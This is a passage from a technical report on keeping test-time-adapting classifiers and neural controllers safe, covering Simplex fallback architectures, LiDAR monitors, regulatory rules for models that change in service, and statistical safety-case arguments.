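With a half-second delay, the monitor has to act while the obstacle is at least 30 metres away. If it acts at 25 metres, the vehicle covers 7.5 metres before braking and hits the obstacle at about 25 km/h.

The last row is the time a camera taking ten images a second needs to fill 25 batches of 64. Under severe noise, the label-free error monitor in the previous section raised its alarms within 25 batches, which is fast for a statistical test but far too slow to trigger emergency braking. A Simplex monitor can act within a fraction of a second because it checks a measured distance instead of collecting evidence over many images.

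The return rule needs a wider margin than the takeover rule, or control could switch back and forth many times a second. Phan and colleagues tested their design on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the fallback takes over when an obstacle would come within 0.41 metres, and returns control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. This guarantees at least four more time steps before the next switch.

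### Controllers that learn in service

In the Neural Simplex Architecture, the neural controller continues to learn while the fallback is in control. It runs in shadow mode, meaning it proposes commands but the system doesn't carry them out. A simulation predicts where each command would have led. If the command would have triggered the switching rule, the learning algorithm gives it a large penalty. Otherwise, the reward depends on how well the command serves the task.

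Phan and colleagues ran the rover 10,000 times through a field of 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of these runs, which provided about 71,000 updates. They then tested the controller without the fallback on 1,000 starting positions.

| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before learning in service | After about 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Would have needed the fallback | 100 | 8 |
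| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

The updates helped more than another three million samples of ordinary training did, probably because they concentrated on situations where the controller was failing. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the test doesn't measure how well the controller handles changing conditions. The rover also still needs its monitor, because eight failures remained.

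The second case study was an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically for people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback turns off the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately under-trained the controller, and the fallback had to take over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs but in none of the remaining 9,600.

These controllers improved because they had a correct training signal. In a test with an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues compared two ways of learning from an unsafe command. One trained on the fallback's safe command instead, and the other trained on the unsafe command with a penalty. Controllers trained the first way still produced unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties produced none. The penalty serves as a label that the program can compute from the physics of the system, whereas test-time adaptation has no equivalent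 signal.

### Fallbacks without a proof

A verified fallback can be hard to build for a complicated system. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the fallback's plans as the system runs, so the fallback itself doesn't have to be verified in advance.

The main controller proposes one command, and a second controller extends it into a plan. A car's plan might end with the car stopped at the roadside. The monitor simulates the plan and accepts it only if every state is safe and the system can remain safe indefinitely from the final state onward. If the plan fails this check, or the check takes too long, the system continues with the last plan that passed. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, provided it starts with a safe plan and the monitor never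 accepts an unsafe one.

In a test of Black-Box Simplex, simulated F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle. The second controller used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system that engineers had analysed mostly for pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, below the usual minimum of 500 feet. Black-Box Simplex, set to a minimum of 1,500 feet, kept them 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

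This design doesn't suit a frozen classifier well, even though the classifier is also an unverified fallback, because the monitor has to check each plan independently. It can do that for aircraft because it has an accurate model of how they fly. It can also simulate whether a vehicle will stop in time, but simulation can't determine whether a figure in the fog is a cyclist.

Even for physical systems, the safety analysis may leave out conditions that occur in practice. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues built a Simplex controller for a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. They ran about 1.19 million simulations to find the states from which the fallback could recover. From these, they predicted that the robot would stray at most 0.681 metres from its path after switching to the fallback.

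To test the design, they used a neural controller whose training they had stopped early. Alone, it strayed up to 2.753 metres from a path with square corners. With Simplex, the maximum was 0.936 metres. This met the requirement but exceeded the prediction, because the simulated paths hadn't included such sharp turns. Simplex also lowered the robot's average speed from 0.81 to 0.50 m/s, partly because the fallback kept control for at least 12.45 seconds after each switch.

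### Why a wrong label is harder to catch

Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers can access the full state of the system. In the delivery vehicle, the classifier supplies part of that state. If adaptation causes the classifier to miss a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on its output has no obstacle to check. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that if a pedestrian is missing from a vehicle's model of its surroundings, all later reasoning can be formally correct and still be wrong about the real road. They add that a distribution shift can invalidate the tests used to set a monitor's thresholds.

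The monitor therefore needs information that doesn't come from the adapting model. Nesti and colleagues built a rover whose monitor and fallback use only LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances directly. Only the untrusted side of the system uses the camera. A separate virtual machine runs the safety functions, so a fault in the neural network or a cyberattack on it can't reach them. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

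*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to a self-driving car. A neural network detects objects, while a simpler geometric algorithm searches the LiDAR data for anything that stands out from the ground. If the algorithm finds an obstacle that the network missed and the car could hit, the monitor applies the brakes.

The algorithm can be simple because it doesn't classify anything. Bansal and colleagues show mathematically that a vehicle can reach its destination without a collision given the areas that obstacles occupy, whatever the obstacles are. They also cite a fatal crash in which a perception system changed its classification of a pedestrian and then ignored the pedestrian. A check for obstacles of any class might have prevented the collision.

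The same check would protect a cyclist if the delivery vehicle's adapted classifier mistook them for a patch of road. It helps less if the classifier mistakes the cyclist for a pedestrian. The LiDAR detects an obstacle in both cases, but the vehicle's software may predict that it will move at walking pace. Bansal and colleagues' formal guarantee covers only stationary obstacles above a minimum height, and they acknowledge that knowing an obstacle's class helps to predict its movement.

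Simplex can limit what a vehicle does after a wrong label because other sensors can detect when a collision is likely. Some classifiers have no such physical check. If an adapted model in a clinic labels a diseased patient healthy, no measurement of distance or speed would reveal the mistake, and the harm may appear only months later.

### What the vehicle could fall back on

A frozen copy of the tested classifier is the easiest fallback to provide, and switching to it stops the effects of class collapse or hostile inputs immediately. But Simplex requires a fallback that works in every state where it may have to take over. The fog that prompted the adaptation also degrades the frozen classifier, and on CCC-Hard the frozen ResNet-50 was right only about 1.5% of the time.

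The two models are also likely to share mistakes, since they started with the same weights and receive the same camera images. Suppose that in fog the frozen classifier misses 30% of cyclists and the adapted one misses 20%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same cyclist only 6% of the time. If the adapted model misses only cyclists that the frozen one also misses, both miss the same cyclist 20% of the time, and the frozen copy can't correct any of the adapted model's misses.

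The frozen classifier is least suitable as a fallback in the conditions where adaptation would help most. When tests show that it is accurate enough to take over, such as in light haze, adaptation usually adds little. The operator can partly compensate by making the task easier after a switch. At walking pace, for example, the vehicle needs to recognise only nearby figures, which fog obscures less.

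A different sensor is less likely to share the classifier's mistakes, but fog affects LiDAR as well. Bansal and colleagues calculate from typical values that haze cuts its range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. They then derive the highest speed at which the vehicle can still stop in time:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the deceleration, L is the longest delay and D is the distance available for stopping. This is the earlier stopping-distance formula solved for speed. The next table is for a LiDAR with a range of 75 metres in clear air, a deceleration of 5 m/s², a delay of half a second and no safety margin.

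| Conditions | LiDAR range | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 75 m | 90 km/h |
| Haze | 7.5 m | 23 km/h |
| Dense fog | 0.75 m | 4 km/h |

The LiDAR fallback remains safe in dense fog only if the vehicle almost stops. If the vehicle can measure the fog, engineers can calculate how much range the LiDAR has lost and set the speed to match. This is an advantage over a frozen classifier, because no comparable formula gives a classifier's accuracy in fog.

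A conservative action, such as braking, pulling over or declining to answer, is often the simplest fallback to verify because it doesn't depend on the correct label. Zheng and colleagues point out that the fallback needn't do everything the learned component does. But the action has to be safe in the circumstances. A vehicle that stops on a foggy motorway may be hit from behind, and turning off an insulin pump doesn't remove the insulin a patient has already received. For fast aircraft, which can't stop, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in non-intersecting circles until a human can intervene.

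Of these fallbacks, only a human can supply the missing label, but people respond slowly. If a driver needs five seconds to take over, a vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels 75 metres in that time. In the F-16 incident, the instructor radioed the student three times to recover, but the student was unconscious and could not respond.

Nesti and colleagues instead involve a human after the emergency. Their rover stops automatically when an obstacle is too close, and the neural network can drive again only after an operator acknowledges the stop. In a delivery vehicle, LiDAR and brakes could similarly prevent the collision, and a person could then decide whether the adapted classifier may resume.

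### Running the adapted model in shadow

An operator could also keep the frozen classifier in service while a second copy, whose predictions aren't used, adapts on the same images. This prevents harmful updates from affecting the vehicle, but it also delays the benefit of helpful ones until the operator puts the adapted copy into service.

In one respect, a classifier is easier to run in shadow than a controller. Phan and colleagues had to simulate what would have happened if the rover had followed the shadow controller's commands. A shadow classifier can process the same image as the frozen one, so the operator can compare their predictions directly.

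However, disagreement alone doesn't show which model is right. The rover's controller can regain control once the measured distances satisfy the return rule, but no physical measurement shows that the adapted classifier has become accurate. The operator would again need labels for some of the inputs on which the models disagree.

For the labels to remain valid, the operator would have to save a copy of the adapted model, wait for the results and then deploy that copy without further updates. This amounts to an ordinary tested release of a model that learned from unlabelled images. It could suit slow changes, such as dust building up on a lens, but morning fog would probably lift before the labels arrived.

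The opposite arrangement uses the adapted model by default and runs the frozen one in the background, which requires one extra pass through the network per image. For hazards, the vehicle could then act on the more cautious of the two predictions. For example, if either model detected a cyclist, the vehicle would drive as though one were there.

With this rule, adaptation can't make the vehicle overlook a cyclist that the frozen model would have detected. In the example above, the combined system would miss 6% of cyclists if the models' mistakes were independent and 20% if the frozen model also missed every cyclist the adapted model missed, compared with 30% for the frozen model alone. This protection needs no labels and takes effect on the first image, but every false detection by either model slows the vehicle. When one model predicts a pedestrian and the other a cyclist, neither answer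 is clearly more cautious, so the vehicle would have to leave room for the movements of both.

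## What safety standards and regulators say about models that change in service

A developer who wants to use test-time adaptation in a safety-related product has to find out whether the model's weights may change after approval. A standard or regulation may prohibit such changes, exclude them from its scope, or not mention them, and people often confuse these three cases. A scope exclusion only means that the document offers no way to show compliance, so the developer has to agree on another basis with the authority. If the document does not mention such changes, its general requirements apply to an adapting model as they do to any other.

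The main safety and regulatory documents for industrial systems, road vehicles, aircraft, medical devices and machinery contain no general ban on updating a model's weights in operation. Some allow it under conditions that are hard to meet without labels.

### General functional safety

IEC 61508 is the international standard for electronic safety systems, and many industries base their own standards on it. Its third part rates software techniques for four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. The 2010 edition rates "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "dynamic reconfiguration" as not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4, and makes no recommendation for or against them at SIL 1.

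A developer may still use a technique rated "not recommended", but has to explain why during safety planning and agree it with the assessor. The first entry covers using AI to respond to faults in the system, and the second covers moving functions to the remaining hardware after a failure. Test-time adaptation, such as a classifier adjusting to fog, does neither. An assessor might well be just as cautious about it, though, because it also makes the software in service differ from the software that engineers tested.

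The international standards bodies ISO and IEC later addressed modern AI in a Technical Report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. A Technical Report describes methods and risks but sets no requirements, so it can neither permit nor forbid learning in service.

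The requirements are to come in a new series, TS 22440. ISO/IEC registered the first part, which covers requirements, in May 2024. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. The scope published by BSI, the British standards body, includes every type of AI technology unless the text specifies otherwise. This scope doesn't automatically exclude models that adapt in service, but developers can't rely on the series' requirements until the final text is published.

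### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with AI in series-production road vehicles. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults. Its scope statement neither excludes models that learn in service nor sets separate conditions for them.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe for its stated use. Developers can choose the technology, but they have to keep the argument valid as the product changes. For an ordinary software update, engineers can review the argument before release. The delivery vehicle's classifier would change after every batch of 64 images, which is every 6.4 seconds at ten images a second, so the argument would have to cover all of those changes in advance.

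### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations for machine learning in its *Concept Paper*, whose second issue covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The paper applies to models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. It excludes online learning, reinforcement learning and advanced automation from its scope, but EASA plans to add more techniques in later issues. EASA describes the paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance.

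The paper also sets a stricter limit, based on assurance levels. Aviation engineers assign each item of hardware or software a level from A, for the most critical, to E, for items with no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept supervised learning only in components without level A or B items. For unsupervised learning, it will accept only level D. Within EASA's process, these limits are effectively temporary prohibitions.

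EASA set this limit because some ways of showing compliance, such as bounds on how well a model generalises to new data, are even less mature for unsupervised learning. It wrote the limit for models that learn from unlabelled data before approval. Test-time adaptation also learns without labels, but it is harder to assess because the data arrives after approval. If EASA extended its guidance to online learning, such methods would most likely start at level D. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, its first formal proposal on AI trustworthiness.

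The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, which has finished its training and stays the same in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The FAA treats the two as separate assurance problems to organise its work, and this separation does not ban learning AI.

Developers will also need a process standard that sets out the steps for producing certification evidence. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has been working on one since 2019. The first version of the standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers offline supervised learning. It excludes models that adapt in service without labels, because their learning is neither offline nor supervised.

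The draft of ED-324 went out for comment on 1 August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's slides for an FAA meeting that month, the committee gave a publication target of June 2026. Publication appears to have been delayed, because EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development. The work programme on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page includes a study of the gaps the standard would have for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027.

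### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest towards a procedure for models that change. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

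The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts of a plan:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, separately and together

The FDA's guidance explicitly covers changes that software makes automatically, which the agency also calls "continuous learning". A plan may allow different changes on different devices, for example to suit one hospital's patients, as long as it states which local conditions justify them. Changes can happen anywhere from once a year or less to continuously during use. In principle, a plan can therefore cover a model that updates itself separately on each device. The FDA says automatic updates are more complex to review and suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for them. It also recommends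 discussing such plans with the agency before applying.

The protocol is harder to reconcile with test-time adaptation, because Tent, for example, applies each update before anyone has tested it. The protocol's performance tests need clinically representative data kept separate from the training data, and acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The tests should compare the changed device with both the original version and the last modified one. If a change fails for a reason the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer must record the failure and not make the change.

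The FDA's comparison with the original version is especially important for detecting slow declines. If each update lowered accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, no practical test would detect the difference between consecutive versions, but after 1,000 updates the model would be ten points less accurate than the original. The original version is the frozen model, which is also the baseline in research on collapse.

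The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. Baumhardt, a consultant on medical device regulation, points out in *Small Change* (2025) that changes outside the plan may make a device "adulterated and misbranded" and lead to seizure or an injunction. The FDA issued the current edition of the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025, and the agency's summary of it describes the same three parts.

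### Machinery in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It places safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" in the category with the strictest assessment, along with machinery that has such systems built in. Manufacturers must involve an independent assessment body in certifying these products.

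The regulation allows a machine's behaviour to evolve, but the manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale and arise from the intended evolution. Published results already show collapse on long streams, so a manufacturer could hardly call it unforeseeable. The manufacturer must also set limits for the safety functions in advance, and section 1.2.1 of Annex III rules out changes during a learning phase that could lead to hazardous situations. This is the closest rule to a prohibition in these sectors, but it does not rule out weight updates that could not lead to such situations.

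A change after sale counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. It must also create a new hazard or increase a risk, and require additional protective measures. Adaptation within the manufacturer's planned limits is therefore not a substantial modification.

The European Parliament and Council did not define "self-evolving behaviour", and experts disagree about whether it includes models whose weights are fixed after training. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it does. On this reading, the risk comes from learned behaviour that engineers can't fully predict, whether the model learned it before or after sale. A frozen neural network that detects people near a machine would then need the same independent assessment as one that keeps learning.

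The narrower reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words. A fixed model doesn't evolve, so the rule about hazards from "intended evolution" during a machine's lifecycle would hardly apply to it. The drafting history is inconclusive. The final text is narrower than an earlier draft, which covered every AI system that performs a safety function, but legislators may have wanted only to exclude AI that doesn't use machine learning. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021) supports both readings to some extent. It raises concerns about software updates that change a machine's behaviour after sale and about whether manufacturers can fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale.

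An official guide may eventually resolve the dispute, though it won't be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved the official guide's first four chapters on 5 November 2026, but the editorial group had not yet agreed on the draft about AI-based safety functions.

An adapting classifier that performs a safety function is covered under either reading, so the dispute matters only for a frozen one. If Intertek is right, a manufacturer that freezes the weights still needs the independent assessment, but the assessment is easier to pass because the assessor can test the model that will be in service.

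### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, mentions in its definition of an AI system that the system may adapt after deployment. For high-risk systems that continue to learn in service, Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and to address any such feedback loops. Self-training on pseudo-labels is such a feedback loop, so a provider would have to show how the system controls error accumulation.

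The second rule, in Article 43, resembles the FDA's change control plans. Changes to a system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment, if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A provider can easily specify which parameters Tent will change, but predicting the resulting performance is much harder because it depends on the incoming data.

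These rules apply only to high-risk systems. Whether AI in a regulated product is high-risk depends on the product and on the AI's role in it. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) offer a general method for deciding, because a complete list of such systems isn't feasible. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Most of the Act does not apply directly to motor vehicles that need EU type approval, but legislators must take its requirements into account when they write new vehicle rules.

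### One classifier under different rules

A camera classifier may update its normalisation parameters after every batch, as Tent does. How safety standards and regulators treat such a classifier depends on the product it is part of and how that product uses its output.

| Use of the classifier | Main rules | Are updates after every batch possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising runways for a pilot in Europe | EASA's concept paper | Outside the guidance, so the developer needs a separate agreement with EASA |
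| Stopping a warehouse robot when a person is near | Machinery Regulation | Yes, with independent assessment and limits set in advance |
| Planning the robot's route, while a laser scanner stops it | Machinery Regulation | Yes, probably without the special assessment for self-evolving safety functions |
| Recognising road users for a delivery van | ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | No specific rule, so the developer has to justify them in the safety case |
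| Finding disease in X-rays in the United States | FDA change control plan | Yes, if the FDA authorises a plan that covers them |

The two robots contain the same classifier, but only the first uses it for a safety function. A separate scanner with its own verified stop, as in a Simplex architecture, can therefore reduce the regulatory burden as well as the risk. The manufacturer still has to include the classifier in the general risk assessment. The delivery van is outside the Machinery Regulation, which excludes motor vehicles but not machinery mounted on them.

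Under a change control plan, the X-ray classifier could test each update before installing it. The device would run the changed model on 1,000 stored and labelled X-rays and install the update only if accuracy met the agreed minimum. Each test would take 16 batches' worth of computation, which is easily manageable in a clinic that takes 200 X-rays a day and so fills a batch of 64 about three times a day. The van updates every 6.4 seconds, and the same test would add 16 batches of computation each time.

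However, the stored X-rays come from before the update. If the clinic has bought a new scanner, the test shows whether the model can still read images from the old one, but not whether it has improved on images from the new one. To measure that improvement, the manufacturer needs labelled images from the new scanner, and could then use some of them for ordinary supervised retraining. Limits on how far the parameters may change would provide the boundaries the FDA suggests, but would only loosely limit the predictions.

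A classifier that only recomputes its means and variances from each batch is a borderline case. Since nothing carries over to the next batch, the developer could reasonably describe it as a fixed program that takes 64 images as input, and test it before release on batches with different mixes of classes. The same argument would work for a version of Tent that returns to its source weights after every batch, but not for continual adaptation, where the parameters depend on every image since the last reset. EASA's paper doesn't specify whether "frozen" refers to the learned weights or to everything that affects the output, so an applicant would have to settle this with the agency first.

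## Whether a safety case can be made for adaptation without labels

No specific rule covers whether a delivery van may use a classifier that adapts, so the developer would have to justify the updates in a safety case. The usual objection is that a model's safety case stops applying once its weights change.

### The argument for freezing and the reply

The argument runs as follows:

1. The evidence that a model is safe comes from tests of one set of weights.
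2. Adaptation replaces these weights with different ones.
3. Nobody can reliably predict how the change will affect the model's behaviour.
4. The evidence therefore no longer supports the model in service.

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) concludes that when developers retrain a model after release, the original safety case may no longer be valid, and current practice would require a full new assessment. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) likewise holds that a model needs complete re-evaluation after an update, unless its developers can guarantee in advance that the update is safe.

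The first premise is slightly too broad, because the hazard analysis, the braking tests and the safety requirements for the classifier don't depend on its weights. The third premise is the easiest to dispute. A proof covering every set of weights that adaptation could reach would make prediction unnecessary.

The reply is that the frozen model's evidence also stops being valid when the data shift. Picardi and colleagues also support this side, pointing out that a safety case rests on assumptions about the environment that can become untrue while the model stays the same. On the same basis, Maharana and colleagues object that frozen models can't recover in unforeseen conditions. In the extreme case of CCC-Hard, *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) calls the frozen model a useless reference for an adapting one.

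The reply is right about conditions that nobody tested, but a developer can test a frozen model on labelled images of fog before release, and the result holds whenever the van meets similar fog. Testing an adapting model in fog covers only the weights it had during the test. Those weights could be different the next time the van enters fog, because they depend on everything its camera has recorded since the last reset.

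The reply also gives no positive evidence for the adapted model. If there is no valid evidence for either model, the developer can restrict operation, for example by keeping the van out of dense fog. Picardi and colleagues list such restrictions as an alternative to retraining.

### How AMLAS ties evidence to one model

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, describes in detail the evidence for a fixed model's safety. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages. The table combines the first two and compares each stage with what happens when Tent updates the van's classifier.

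| Stage | Evidence for a fixed model | With an update after every unlabelled batch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and requirements | Hazards, and limits on the classifier's errors | Still valid |
| Data | Checks of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance | Nobody checks the incoming images |
| Learning | A log of design decisions, and tests of candidate models | The program keeps every update without testing it |
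| Verification | Tests on independent labelled data, and proofs where possible | No labels from the new conditions |
| Deployment | Tests on the hardware in the vehicle | New weights enter service at once |

Training involves chance, so each candidate model is different, and the developers verify the one they choose. Even a small change to that model calls for more tests. In Paterson and colleagues' example of a road-sign detector, the vehicle's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the weights less precisely, so the developers repeat the verification on that computer. Tent changes the model with every batch, so it would call for new tests each time.

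Picardi and colleagues propose transfer assurance, which would avoid repeating the whole process after retraining. Developers first identify the assumptions in the safety case that could fail and build a monitor for each. For a speech recogniser trained on adult voices, for example, a monitor would check whether the speaker is an adult. When a monitor detects a change, people assess how it affects the safety case. They can then restrict operation or retrain the model. If they retrain only some layers, they may be able to keep the evidence for the others and repeat only part of AMLAS.

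This proposal covers only offline retraining. Picardi and colleagues don't expect anyone to automate the impact assessment, and they say they have no strategy yet for redoing only part of the assurance when a model learns incrementally. People could not assess every update at a rate of 13,500 a day.

Several researchers want to revise safety cases while a system is operating. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) says that an automated vehicle should never operate under an invalid safety argument, and uses field data to decide when the argument needs revision. But *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that existing methods don't directly address how to regenerate arguments automatically. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a fundamental mismatch between fast, unpredictable changes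 in AI and the rigorous documentation that assurance needs.

Faster documentation would not supply the missing labels. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) quotes UL 4600's requirement that evidence rest on factual, objective data. A pseudo-label doesn't meet this requirement because it is only the model's own prediction. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that runtime monitors usually report whether the system has violated a constraint, without giving a probability of failure.

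With updates this frequent, the safety case would have to cover the whole adaptation procedure, meaning the source weights, the update rule and its settings, and any resets. The developer would need evidence that this procedure produces acceptable models on whatever data the van encounters.

### How many streams a test needs

One way to get this evidence is to run the procedure on many streams and count the collapses. Each stream is one trial, regardless of how many images it contains, because one harmful update can affect every later prediction. A run of 7.5 million images without a collapse therefore counts as one success.

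If the probability of collapse is p per stream, the chance that n independent streams all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent streams, none collapsed | 95% upper bound per stream |
|---|---|
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| about 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one stream collapses, the number of streams needed for a bound of 0.1% rises to about 4,740. Three thousand streams, each as long as a CCC run, would contain 22.5 billion images, which would take 71 years to record at ten images a second.

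Full resets make the test much shorter, because each interval between resets counts as a separate stream. At 64,000 images per interval, 3,000 intervals take about 222 days to record. But a van that drives eight hours a day goes through 4.5 intervals a day, so a bound of 0.1% on the probability of collapse per interval would still allow about 1.6 collapses per van per year.

The 27 runs in a full set of CCC results are not independent samples of deployments, because they share the same photographs, corruption formulas and settings. If the three speeds never affected the outcome, the runs would provide only nine independent results, and the upper bound would be 28% instead of 10.5%. Thousands more runs would tighten the bound for CCC, but not for a real deployment such as a van whose camera lens collects dust.

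To get a bound that applies to the van, the developer would have to draw routes, seasons and cameras at random from the planned deployments. Recordings from 3,000 vans in one city on the same foggy morning wouldn't be enough, because a fog that makes one model collapse would probably affect many others. Somebody would also have to label part of each recording. At 100 labelled disagreements between the frozen and adapted models per stream, checking all 3,000 streams once would take 300,000 labels. The argument for freezing also applies to the adaptation procedure, so if the developer then changed the source weights or the learning rate, the test would have to start again.

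### Four arguments that need fewer streams

A developer could try to avoid most of this testing by using one of four arguments.

| Argument | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| Engineers have verified every model that adaptation can reach | The verification covers the new conditions |
| Adaptation can do only limited harm compared with the frozen model | The frozen model is acceptable in the new conditions, and any assumptions about the missing labels hold |
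| The surrounding system stays safe whatever the classifier outputs | Independent, verified components control every hazard |
| Updates enter service only after a labelled test | The labels arrive in time and represent the conditions of use |

### Verifying every reachable model

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues start with a model that meets a requirement and look for a region T of weights around it in which every model does:

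average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ, for every θ′ in T

Here φ measures failure (one minus accuracy in the experiments), θ′ is a set of weights, x and y are an input and its label from the original task, and δ is the highest acceptable value. The region is usually a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. To check the box, a program feeds these ranges through the network and computes the lowest and highest value each output could take. If an update moves a weight outside its range, the program sets it to the nearest limit. The guarantee therefore holds for any update rule and any new data.

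Take the earlier example in which a normalisation layer with 2,048 features feeds straight into the last layer, and the last layer's weights for "pedestrian" and "cyclist" differ by 0.05 for each feature. If each shift can move by at most a, the difference between the two logits can change by at most

2048 × 0.05 × a = 102.4a

If the correct logit leads by 1 on an image, the box has to keep every shift within about 0.0098 of its source value. In the earlier example, shifts of 0.02 were enough to change the prediction from cyclist to pedestrian.

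The developer can check the region only on a sample of labelled images, so the result needs a margin for chance. For 95% confidence, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' formula gives a margin of √(ln 20 / 2N) for N images, which is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 images. A guarantee of 90% accuracy would then require the lowest accuracy that the program calculates for the box to be at least 93.9%.

The calculated ranges become looser with every layer, so the method allows only small changes in the early layers of a deep network. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a small network with two convolutional layers, but with a ResNet-18 they restricted later updates to the last layer. Tent, however, updates normalisation layers throughout the network. Its predictions also depend on the other images in the batch, which a proof about one image at a time doesn't cover.

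A larger problem for the van is that the guarantee applies only to the original task. If that task consists of photographs from clear days, the guarantee covers accuracy on those, but the van may still misclassify images in fog. The developer could also certify the box on labelled images of fog, but the box contains the source weights, so the frozen model would have to meet the requirement in fog too. If this certification succeeds, the van can therefore meet the requirement without adaptation, though adaptation may still improve its accuracy.

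In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) applied the same idea to controllers in small grid worlds, where a program can list every state and mark the unsafe actions. They trained a controller to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, adapted it to a lake with holes in different places, and then tested it on the original lake.

| Adaptation method | Safe runs on the original lake | Success on the new lake |
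|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10% | 100% |
| Penalty on changes to important weights | 60% | 100% |
| Weights kept inside the verified box | 100% | 100% |

The penalty is the same kind as EATA's, and the result shows that such a penalty can fail where a hard limit works. The guarantee again covers only the original lake. The proof doesn't carry over to the van's classifier because no developer could list every image a camera might record.

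### Limiting harm relative to the frozen model

Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Whether to Adapt*, study the difference

D = error of the adapted model − error of the frozen model

on the new data. Their method calculates an upper bound on D and accepts the update only if the bound is below a chosen negative margin. Otherwise the frozen model stays in service.

They also prove that unlabelled inputs alone can't provide a useful bound, because the same inputs are compatible with opposite labels, as in the earlier example with 100 disputed images. The method therefore needs either an assumption about how labels relate to inputs or some labels from the new conditions.

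In an artificial problem with two possible inputs, the method accepted a helpful update in all 1,000 repetitions and never accepted a harmful one. On real forest-cover data, it rejected every update. This prevented harm, since adapting without the check raised the error by up to 2.75 points, but it also missed some gains of less than a point that a direct test with 10,000 new labels found.

For Tent on corrupted images, the bound was too loose to be useful because one term alone added 45.9 percentage points. Ariq and colleagues present this result as a limitation. Their theory also covers only a single update and a fixed distribution, and they say it doesn't certify continual streams.

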